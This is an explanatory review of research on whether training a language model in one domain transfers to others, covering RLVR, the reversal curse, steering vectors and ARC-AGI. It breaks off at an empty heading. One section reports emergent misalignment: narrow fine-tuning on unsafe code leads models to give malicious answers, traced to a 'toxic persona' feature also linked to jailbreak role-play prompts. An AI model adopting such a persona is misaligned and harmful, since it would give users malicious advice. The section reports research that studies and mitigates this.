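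One prompt was to write a resignation email to a boss. In the RLVR model's response, 14 tokens had a different rank in the original model's predictions, compared with 158 in the SFT model's response. The 158 included "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which belong in the working for a mathematics problem. This difference fits how the two methods work, since RLVR reinforces text the model itself produces, while SFT trains it to imitate another model's text.

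A second measure of drift fits the explanation less well. The researchers recorded the numbers each model computes internally as it processes text, reduced them to two main dimensions, and measured how far their centre had moved. On non-reasoning tasks, the centre had moved almost the same distance for the RLVR model (36.9 units) and the thinking SFT model (38.2), but their average scores were 53.2 and 21.1. For the non-thinking SFT model, it had moved 113.7 units, yet that model still scored higher than the thinking one.

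The experiment also used a learning rate 50 times as high for SFT as for RLVR. The learning rate scales each adjustment to the weights, so a high one can cause drift by itself. The two methods may need different rates, but without SFT runs at lower rates we can't tell how much of the damage comes from imitation.

"Forgetting" may also be too strong a word. The SFT models scored 2.3 and 3.3 on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell factual content from hallucinations. Guessing between two options would score about 50, so these models have probably stopped giving answers that the scoring program can read. That is still a loss for users, but it may be easier to repair than lost knowledge.

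### Law, finance and medicine

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about RLVR. They compared 18 open models with the models they were trained from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which includes medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 2.87 percentage points in the domains it had covered and lowered it by 3.19 points in the others.

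Out-of-domain results ranged from a drop of 27.89 points to a gain of 24.34. Of the 18 models, 12 declined, and the median change was about −2.5 points. Each model's result is an average weighted by the number of questions in each benchmark, so a large benchmark can outweigh several smaller ones. Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B, which had trained on code, improved on six of its nine out-of-domain tests, and rose from 11.4 to 80.1 per cent on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8k. But it dropped from 61.7 to 17.5 per cent on LegalBench, a large set of legal questions, and its overall out-of-domain score fell by 23.31 points.

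In this comparison, mathematics and code seemed to help each other. Models trained only on mathematics gained 4.77 points on code, and models trained only on code gained 15.44 points on mathematics. Some of these gains probably occurred because the starting models couldn't yet answer properly, as the jump on GSM8k suggests.

The researchers' controlled experiment removes many of the differences between the models. They used RLVR to train three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Each copy received 40,000 problems in either mathematics, code or other subjects that call for knowledge. These are some of the results, in per cent.

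| Test | Before | Mathematics training | Code training | Knowledge training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| GSM8k (mathematics) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
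| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

Mathematics training raised scores on six of the seven programming tests. It is doubtful that code training helps mathematics in return, since it raised two of the four mathematics scores and lowered the other two. Law scores barely changed, whatever the training subject. Finance scores fell in all three cases, and scores on the two medical tests moved in opposite directions.

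Hu and colleagues attribute this to how similar the tasks' reasoning is. They had one language model solve a sample of the tasks and another label each step as planning, checking, carrying out an operation and so on. The mix of steps differed least between mathematics and code (a divergence of 0.18) and most between code and the knowledge tasks (0.69). The labels are coarse, but they suggest why a habit learned in algebra would help more with writing a program than with reading a statute.

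More training widened the gap. After 100 steps of mathematics training, the model had gained 1.74 points in mathematics and lost 0.31 elsewhere. After 1,200 steps, it had gained 4.72 and lost 1.47. But even the direction of the effect on other domains depends on the starting model. When the researchers repeated the mathematics training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, its out-of-domain accuracy rose by a statistically significant 1.41 points.

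### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Huan and colleagues found that RLVR on mathematics improved performance on non-reasoning tasks by about 7.6 points, while Hu and colleagues found that it lowered performance outside mathematics by 1.8 points. Both results can be right because the experiments differ in nearly every important respect.

The most important difference is probably the starting model. Almost any training that rewards correct, readable answers can teach a base model to respond to requests, so its scores may rise on tests unrelated to the training subject. The model in Hu and colleagues' controlled experiment had already learned to respond, so it had much less to gain this way. It was also far smaller, with 1.5 billion weights against 14 billion. Hu and colleagues found no sign that larger models transfer better, but they compared only a few model families, and in one of them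 the two sizes came from different base models.

The tests differ as well. None of Huan and colleagues' four non-reasoning tests requires professional knowledge. Their healthcare exam does, but it counts as other reasoning, and RLVR raised the score only from 37.6 to 40.2.

The choice of metric can reverse a result. In an appendix, Hu and colleagues recalculated the results of their survey of 18 models as relative gains, and the average out-of-domain loss of 3.19 points became a gain of 90.61 per cent. That average includes a 672 per cent gain for Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, which can't be right because none of the model's out-of-domain scores rose by more than about 6 per cent. Without that entry, the average gain is still about 56 per cent, because a few models started from scores close to zero.

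The disagreement is smaller on tests where the starting model already gave usable answers. Huan and colleagues' RLVR model gained 0.8 points on following instructions and 6.3 on common sense about time. Hu and colleagues' mathematics model lost 0.1 points in law, gained 2.0 on one medical test and lost 2.8 on the other. Finance, which fell by 7.3 points, is the clearest exception. Neither experiment showed that training on mathematics makes a model much better at distant subjects.

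### Which subjects benefit from others

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built Guru, a collection of problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation, which means predicting a program's output or input without running it. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time.

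The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when they trained on problems from other domains. They improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless they trained on problems of that kind. The pattern was very similar at both model sizes. Within mathematics and code, training on other domains raised scores more on easier tests than on hard ones such as AIME. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models had already seen plenty of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so reinforcement learning in another subject could bring out that knowledge. Their results may slightly overstate transfer, because for each run they reported the version of the model with the best average across the tests.

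In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much the same asymmetry in Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained it on 5,000 problems from each of four domains in turn. The logic problems were knights-and-knaves puzzles, where the solver works out from several people's statements who always tells the truth and who always lies. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

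| Training subject | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did. Both kinds of training probably brought out an ability the model already had, since the puzzles are unlikely to teach nearly as much algebra as algebra problems do. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which random or even wrong rewards improved reasoning in Qwen models, with much weaker effects in other model families.

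GPQA, the science test, has four options per question, so guessing should score 25 per cent. The model started between 8 and 11 per cent, which suggests that many of its answers were unreadable. Mathematics training raised its score to 19.6 per cent, still worse than guessing, so the gain of 9 points is no evidence that the model learned any science.

### Learning to answer and learning to reason

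One way to separate the two is to repeat the training with a model that already follows instructions. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) did this with a base and an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. On ZebraLogic, a test of grid puzzles in which the solver uses clues to match people to houses, jobs and so on, the base model scored 0.3 per cent before training, 21.5 after mathematics training and 31.2 after code training. The instruction-tuned version already scored 31.5 before any of this training, and scored 29.7 after mathematics and 32.1 after code. So training on mathematics or code mostly gave the base model something that ordinary instruction tuning would also have provided.

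On knights-and-knaves puzzles, by contrast, the instruction-tuned model's score rose from 10.1 to 25.0 per cent after mathematics training. This gain is harder to explain as the model learning to follow instructions.

Li and colleagues also showed how much the layout of the prompt can matter. After they trained the instruction-tuned model on knights-and-knaves puzzles, the same weights scored 73.2 per cent on MATH500 with the prompt layout used in training and 1.8 per cent with the standard Qwen layout. Someone who had tried only the standard layout might have concluded that training on the puzzles had wiped out the model's mathematical ability.

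Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, reported some of the largest gains between domains. Their software generates new problems for more than 100 kinds of task. They trained an instruction-tuned, 3-billion-weight Qwen model on one category of task at a time. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8 to 52.9 per cent and its geometry score from 0.8 to 23.2 per cent.

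Training on games also raised the model's algebra score by 21.8 points, although the model learned very little about games. In a related experiment, its success rate on a game absent from its training rose only from zero to 3.3 per cent. Such a small improvement at games can't explain the large gain in algebra. The model may have learned to work more carefully, or to present its answers properly, since the reward included a bonus for correct formatting. Working carefully would be useful in other domains, but a gain from better formatting would not be much evidence of better reasoning.

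The losses were small, with algebra training and games training each lowering scores on ARC-style puzzles by a little over 2 points. To see whether the gains extended beyond the tasks they had generated, the researchers trained models on algebra, arithmetic and geometry together and tested them on established mathematics benchmarks. The Qwen model gained 9.7 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 0.5 on GSM8k. A Llama model gained 1.1 points on MATH and 0.5 on GSM8k, both within the range of chance variation.

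Some training seems to add an ability. Cheng and colleagues measured how often at least one of many attempts at a problem succeeds. On AIME, the 7-billion-weight base model caught up with its trained version once each had 64 attempts, so training had mostly made existing solutions more frequent. On logic-grid puzzles, the trained model stayed ahead. It had been trained on such puzzles and scored 39.4 on them, while two models that other developers had trained from the same base on mathematics alone scored 1.0 and 0.6. The difference between AIME and the puzzles is less clear for the larger model, whose trained version stayed ahead on AIME too.

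Training in another domain may therefore improve a model most easily in subjects where it has the least to learn. Practice in mathematics has done little to teach it skills it lacks, such as solving grid puzzles.

### When training does harm

Programming performance fell the most in these experiments. Li and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. The base model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, fell from 70.1 to 23.8 per cent. The instruction-tuned model's score fell by only 3 points after the same training.

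Training on two subjects together can lower a score far more than training on either alone. For the base model, mathematics training lowered the average programming score by 3.2 points and puzzle training raised it by 3.9, but training on both lowered it by 22.6. Scores on two programming tests can also move in opposite directions. After training on a set of ordinary mathematics problems, the base model's HumanEval score rose from 70.1 to 82.0 per cent, while its score on MBPP, another set of short exercises, fell from 64.8 to 39.2. The model probably didn't become both much better and much worse at simple programming, so the scores may reflect differences in how it lays out its answers.

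Training on harder problems in one domain can also lower a model's performance in another. When Cheng and colleagues kept mainly the hard mathematics problems, their model scored 21.7 per cent on AIME, a mathematics test, compared with 15.8 per cent when trained on the unfiltered set. But it scored 73.1 on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 82.3 with the unfiltered set. The harder problems made little difference to its score on LiveCodeBench, a more demanding programming test.

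The order in which a model trains on subjects also affects its scores. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a model trained only on science scored 38.3 per cent on the science test. Further training on mathematics lowered its score to 25.4 per cent, whereas a model trained on mathematics first and then science scored 40.8 per cent. The gaps between training orders were larger with three subjects.

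| Training schedule | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each subject alone (three models) | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |
| All three mixed together | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |

Forgetting can't explain the 63.8 in logic, because logic came last in that schedule. The earlier training must have made logic harder to learn. Testing a model before and after one round of training would miss this kind of negative transfer.

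Mixing the subjects gave the best average. Cheng and colleagues also found that training on all six domains generally matched or beat training on one, when the mixture included as many problems from each domain as the single-domain training had. Li and colleagues got their highest overall average by training on mathematics, code and puzzles together, though this model scored 49.7 per cent on puzzles, compared with 62.0 per cent after training on puzzles alone.

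Developers who want a broadly capable model therefore have good reason to train it on many subjects and little need to rely on transfer.

### Small models and undisclosed training data

The largest models in these single-domain experiments have 32 billion weights, and most have between 1.5 and 14 billion. The 2026 experiments by Yang and colleagues used a model with only 4 billion. Nearly all the models are Qwen models or derived from them, and that family may respond unusually readily to reinforcement learning. None of the studies graded fiction written by the models.

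Larger models might transfer more, because they have learned more knowledge and skills that training in another subject could bring out. Outside researchers can't easily check this, since frontier laboratories do not disclose their training mixtures. If a new model is better at both mathematics and law, its developers may have trained it on legal questions as well.

Stojanovski and colleagues compared models on generated tasks. Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 63.5 and 59.5 per cent, while the best general-purpose model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 41.5. The reasoning models led across many kinds of task, which the researchers took as a sign that reasoning training develops broadly applicable skills. That may be true, but the models came from different developers and differed in much more than their reasoning training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of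 that training. A proper test would need two copies of the same large model, one of them trained without the subject in question, and so far only the AI laboratories can run it.

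## Why does some learning spread while other learning stays put?

Training on mathematics raised scores in some subjects and left others almost unchanged, but scores can't show what changed inside the models. Experiments on simpler cases give some idea of what did. In some, a model misses the most obvious consequence of a fact it has just learned, while in others, training on a narrow set of examples changes how a model answers questions about unrelated subjects.

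One hypothesis that could explain both results is that training has broad effects when it changes a representation that many tasks already use, and local effects when it only links one phrase to another. A model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers. A representation is a pattern in these numbers that stands for a concept, such as caution or a particular city, and researchers can sometimes find one. Some of the evidence counts against this hypothesis.

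### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. Thirty facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each of these facts had 30 paraphrases in the same order. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed.

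The researchers then asked about the first two groups of facts in both directions. The table gives the percentage of exact answers from the largest GPT-3 model.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50.0 is partly a scoring effect, because matching a whole description exactly is harder than matching a name. The zeros are real failures, because when given a description, the models assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one, so they hadn't learned even a weak link from description to name. Larger models did no better, and a small GPT-3 model still failed after training on 40,000 sentences.

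Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because outsiders don't know what GPT-4's training data contained and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold personal information. However, Llama-1 models without such post-training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

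The reversal curse probably arises because models learn to predict text in only one direction. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on the sentence "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B after A, but not A after B. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training may add information about B to the model's representation of A while leaving its representation of B unchanged.

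Newer models have the same problem. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) repeated the celebrity experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, scoring four possible names for each description. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time, but the fine-tuned model was almost never right. It always gave the highest scores to names that had come after a description in training, whatever the question. Training had taught it which names tend to finish a sentence, and this overrode any knowledge of who had done what.

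### When a model can reverse a fact

Language models can work out that "A is B" implies "B is A" when the fact is in the prompt, but they fail when it is only in their weights. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 each statement in one order and asked for it in the other, and nearly every model size scored 100 per cent. Lampinen and colleagues put the whole set of celebrity facts in Gemini's prompt and got almost perfect results.

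Changing the training text also helps. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the training sentences, then trained on these as well. Accuracy on reversed questions rose almost to the level reached when the facts were in the prompt. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on the same text backwards, with names kept intact. Both methods make the model more useful, but correct answers to reversed questions are then weaker evidence of generalisation, because the training text already covers the reverse direction.

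A fact that belongs to a larger body of knowledge is easier to reverse. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories, based on real animals and objects but given nonsense names. Models fine-tuned on these facts in the ordinary way did better than chance on reversals. The researchers suggest that related facts may provide another way to reach the reversed fact. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may more easily conclude that eagles are birds if it has also learned that eagles have wings.

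Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found a stranger remedy. They fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion weights on 100 invented married couples. When trained only on facts such as "The husband of Alice is Bob", the model never learned to name Bob's wife. They then added statements that seem to contain no information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", and repeated the original facts six times. After this training, the model answered about half of the reversed questions correctly.

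From the added sentences, the model learns that "Alice's husband" is named Bob and that his wife is Alice. It also learns that Bob's name is Bob. If it treats "Alice's husband" and "Bob" as the same person because they share a name, it can infer that Bob's wife is Alice, even though none of the added sentences directly states this. But the method is fragile. A plainer version, with "The name of Alice is Alice", didn't work at all. Accuracy was nearly 100 per cent when the names were single-token numbers but only 10 per cent for three-token names, so the model had not learned a general rule for reversing facts.

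### A city inferred from distances

In other experiments, models infer things that no training example states. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) calls this inductive out-of-context reasoning. The evidence is spread across many training examples, and none of it is in the prompt when the model has to use what it inferred.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and compass directions from known cities to places with labels such as "City 50337". The labels stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. One distance narrows a place down to a circle on the globe, and further distances from other cities narrow it to a point. The model saw about 5,000 examples for each place, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away from it, so the model couldn't rely on an obvious neighbour.

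The models correctly named the city a label stood for 56 per cent of the time, without being able to write out any reasoning. They also assigned a 57 per cent probability to the correct local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The five cities are famous, so a model might name one by luck. The researchers therefore measured how often it gave the same answer for the wrong labels, and the models consistently beat that baseline.

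They also trained GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions with random names. If the function adds 14, for example, an input of 5 gives 19. The model could then write a definition for most of these functions. It could also work out the input from an output, although it had been trained only to predict outputs from inputs.

That seems to contradict the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model could invert the functions because the examples connected a new label to existing knowledge. It already knew from pretraining how to invert simple functions, so once it had identified "add 14" it could subtract. On this account, the celebrity sentences created a new and arbitrary link, and the model could not have learned from pretraining who had directed Daphne Barrington's film.

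Putting the training material in the prompt helped with reversals but not here. GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning on thousands, although it could not write out its reasoning in this comparison. Fine-tuning was also unreliable. When each example came from one of two unnamed functions, the models identified the pair better than the baseline did, but still poorly.

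### What fine-tuning changed inside the model

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated several of these tasks with Gemma 3 12B, an open model, and examined what the training had changed. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. They put the add-on in a single layer and recorded what it contributed to the activations on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The contributions almost always lay along the same line, which means the add-on did little more than add multiples of one fixed list of numbers, known as a steering vector.

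To test this explanation, the researchers trained a single vector $v$ directly instead of the add-on, changing the activations $h$ to $h + v$. For the cities and functions, they added the vector only where the label appeared. The vector worked at least as well as LoRA on every task where LoRA had generalised.

One of these tasks trained the model to choose the safer of two options in invented scenarios, without labelling the safer one. The model could then identify itself as cautious. The vector extracted from its LoRA add-on favoured the words "lowering" and "cautious", and words for reduction in Chinese, Kannada and Russian. The match is imperfect, since "clarinet" was also in the top ten, but it suggests the training strengthened a general idea of caution that the model already had.

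Wang and colleagues' "fuzzy hypothesis" is that the model already represents the concept, many of its internal processes use that representation, and training pushes the activations towards it. Their results for cities and functions complicate this account. The learned vector did not resemble the difference between the activations for "London" and those for the label "City 12345", although it should have if training simply made the label activate the model's existing representation of London. Repeated training runs also produced quite different vectors.

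The same examples can also produce broad or local learning depending on how much of the model is trained. LoRA applied to all layers hardly generalised on either cities or functions, while LoRA applied to a single well-chosen layer did much better on functions and had some success on cities. The researchers think that training only one layer probably prevented overfitting, which means learning the training examples too specifically.

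A similar mechanism may explain some of the transfer from reinforcement learning. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that training one steering vector in one layer recovered a substantial part of the reasoning gains from full training. A change this small is unlikely to contain much new mathematics, which fits the earlier signs that reinforcement learning often brings out abilities a model already has.

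### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad output can make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. For example, a model fine-tuned only to write unsafe code might begin to give malicious answers to everyday questions.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes this spread to features that represent kinds of character. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then strengthened individual features in the original model to see which caused misaligned answers. The most effective feature, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining data. It also responded to prompts that try to get around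 a model's safety training by having it play a different character.

This suggests why the damage spreads. A model can get better at producing bad code or bad advice by becoming more like a character who would produce it. Such a character also behaves badly on other subjects, so strengthening the feature affects answers unrelated to the training examples.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the personas used to get around safety training. Strengthening individual features in well-behaved models produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rate back almost to normal. These direct interventions are better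 evidence than a correlation between features and behaviour. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

A single persona explains only part of how misalignment spreads. Vetter and colleagues found that the same fine-tuning weakened features connected with safety and with the model's identity as an assistant. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions, whereas a character that took over completely should behave more consistently. Activation changes on training prompts overlapped moderately or strongly with those on test prompts. Activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning also helped predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The spread of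 misalignment therefore seems to depend partly on how the model already represents each question.

Emergent misalignment is good evidence that narrow training can have broad effects, but it mostly spreads a way of behaving, rather than knowledge or skill. A model that starts giving malicious medical advice hasn't learned any medicine. So skill in algebra could stay confined to algebra even if malicious behavior spreads easily.

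### Features shared between languages

Researchers can also look for shared representations by asking a model the same question in different languages. Anthropic investigated whether Claude has separate French and Chinese versions running side by side or a common core, and found features shared by English, French and Chinese. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, summarises a related finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku processed the same prompt in three languages using similar circuits, which are connected features that carry out a computation.

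*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders (2025)* trained models on different proportions of English and other languages, and found that they developed shared representations even when no language dominated. Sharing therefore doesn't seem to depend on translating everything into English, the language that dominates most training data. Adjusting a small set of features in a model's final layers could also change the language of its output. This suggests that much of the processing is common to all the languages, and that the output language is determined near the end.

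If a model uses the same features for English and French, something it learns in English could be available in French without separate training. But finding shared features doesn't prove that this happens. A direct test would be to teach a model a new fact in only one language and then ask about it in another.

Shared concepts may not be enough to make a fact usable in every direction. Berglund and colleagues cite an analysis of English-to-Mandarin translation in which training examples with the Mandarin first influenced the model's translations far less than examples with the English first. Languages are also a favourable case for sharing concepts, because a question and its translation have the same content, while algebra and contract law have much less in common.

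### Testing the shared-representation hypothesis

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, tested the hypothesis more directly by controlling the representations. They trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, from scratch on artificial facts such as "Tom's wife is Mary". The training data included both directions of every fact for one set of people, but only one direction for another set. They then tested the models on the missing direction.

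In one version, the researchers represented each person with a unique vector instead of a name, and the models learned to reverse facts well. Their mean reciprocal rank ranged from 0.81 to 0.975, where 1 means the right answer always ranked first, and a model that always ranked it second would score 0.5. When the researchers gave each person a two-token name, as in ordinary text, every standard transformer design they tried had an accuracy of 0.0 per cent.

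Wang and Sun propose two reasons for the difference. A standard model may represent Mary one way when it reads her name and another way when it predicts it, so it can't combine the two directions of a fact. People with similar names also share parts of their representations, so learning about one interferes with learning about another. When the researchers redesigned the model to predict concepts instead of words, it began to reverse facts, but its performance fell as more people shared a first or last name. The researchers also had to know where in the network to find the concepts, which makes the redesign hard to apply to ordinary text.

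*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) provides evidence that a model's success on reversed questions may not show much generalization. The researchers trained models to fill in words hidden from sentences. On the invented celebrities, BERT, an older model designed for this kind of training, answered 86.4 per cent of reversed questions correctly, and a version of Gemma 3 answered 45.0 per cent. Both scores fell to zero when the training never hid the celebrity's name. Reversal depended on practice at predicting the name, much as it had when other researchers added reversed sentences to the training data.

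They then looked for a shared representation of each fact and found little sign of one. The activations for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. In Gemma, a linear classifier couldn't identify from the difference in activations whether two statements were a fact and its reverse or two unrelated facts. The models seemed to have stored each fact and its reverse separately. A nonlinear link might still exist, but answering in both directions isn't enough to show that a model has a single piece of knowledge.

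The hypothesis may also be circular if researchers call a representation shared only after they have seen learning spread. In a stricter test, they would identify the representation before training, predict on which tasks the model's behaviour should change, and then check those tasks along with others where it should stay the same. The steering experiments and the predictions by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues partly meet this standard for misalignment. To test transfer between school and professional subjects this way, researchers would first need to find out which representations, if any, a model uses for both algebra and contract reading.

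## Can models work out an unfamiliar task on the spot?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained a model on one thing and looked for effects elsewhere. The ARC-AGI benchmarks test learning during the test. The test-taker has to work out an unstated rule from a few examples, or by trial and error. Chollet created the first version in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence as efficiency in gaining skills, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the series. On the newest version, the best language model scored 0.5 per cent in March 2026. By September another had scored 99.9 per cent, but it scored only 62.7 per cent when the test software kept less of the model's earlier thinking.

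### Grid puzzles

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of the first two versions. Each task has a few demonstration pairs, typically three, each with an input grid and an output grid. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours, which language models usually receive as digits. The test-taker works out the rule that turns inputs into outputs, then has two attempts at applying it to a new input. Here is an invented task, smaller than most real ones, in which 0 is an empty cell.

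```
Demonstration 1       Demonstration 2       Test
0 4 0     0 0 0       6 0 0     0 0 0       0 8 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0       0 0 2  →  6 0 0       5 8 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 7     0 4 7       6 0 0     6 0 2       0 0 0     ? ? ?
```

The first demonstration fits the rule "move every coloured cell to the bottom row", but the second does not, because the upper 6 stops on top of the lower one. Both fit a rule that coloured cells fall until they reach the bottom row or land on another coloured cell. The answer therefore has a 5 in the bottom left corner and two 8s at the bottom of the middle column.

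The tasks assume only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple geometry and counting, which children typically acquire before age four. People wrote every task, and each follows a different rule. Two people who tried ARC-AGI-1's private tasks scored 97 and 98 per cent.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the same format but used harder rules, which often involve several steps. The benchmark's latest paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second. At least two untrained testers solved each ARC-AGI-2 task.

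Larger models and more pretraining hardly helped with these puzzles. Language models first improved substantially with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. Models that answer without reasoning at length first still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

### How small systems solve the puzzles

The foundation also runs competitions where programs must solve hidden tasks cheaply. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks.

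In 2024, teams did much better with test-time training, in which the program fine-tunes a language model on a puzzle's demonstrations before trying to solve it. For the falling cells, it would train on the two demonstrations and on altered copies of them, perhaps with the colours swapped. It would then use the adjusted weights for that puzzle only. The method reached 53.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 in the 2024 competition. NVARC, the NVIDIA team that won in 2025, combined it with a large supply of generated practice puzzles. Its model had four billion weights and scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, at 20 cents per task.

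Chollet and colleagues count test-time training as one kind of refinement loop, a procedure that repeatedly improves a solution using feedback. In other loops, a language model proposes many written rules or computer programs, software tests each one on the demonstrations, and the model revises them based on the errors. The rule "Move every coloured cell to the bottom row" would pass the first demonstration above but fail the second, so the model would have a specific error to correct. The company Poetiq built such a loop around Gemini 3 Pro, which raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31 to 54 per cent and its cost per task from $0.81 to $31. Like reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, these loops need a way to check answers, which the demonstrations provide here.

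Some of the networks are tiny. The Tiny Recursive Model has seven million weights and improves a draft answer in up to 16 steps. It scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has only 76,000 weights and no pretraining. It starts from random weights for each puzzle and looks for the shortest description of that puzzle. It solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes for each on a single graphics card.

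None of these small networks could read a contract, so solving the puzzles does not require a broad range of abilities. Their skill may not even transfer well to other puzzles in the same format. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a network with 75 million weights, trained from scratch on ARC data, solved about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks but about 17 per cent of ARC-AGI-2.

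### The grid puzzles become familiar

General-purpose models improved quickly on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize supplied the figures for December 2025, and Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the one for GPT-5.6.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.0 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | 54 |
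| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Over 90 |

The foundation doubts that better reasoning explains all of this progress. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour each digit stands for, yet the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta. Its training data must have included a lot of ARC material, though not necessarily any of the private tasks.

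A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning behind the correct ones. New puzzles would then usually resemble ones in the training data, leaving the model less to work out on the spot. ARC Prize believes this happened to both versions, whether or not the developers intended it. If so, the scores still reflect generalisation to unseen puzzles, but only within a domain the model has practised heavily.

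### Games without instructions

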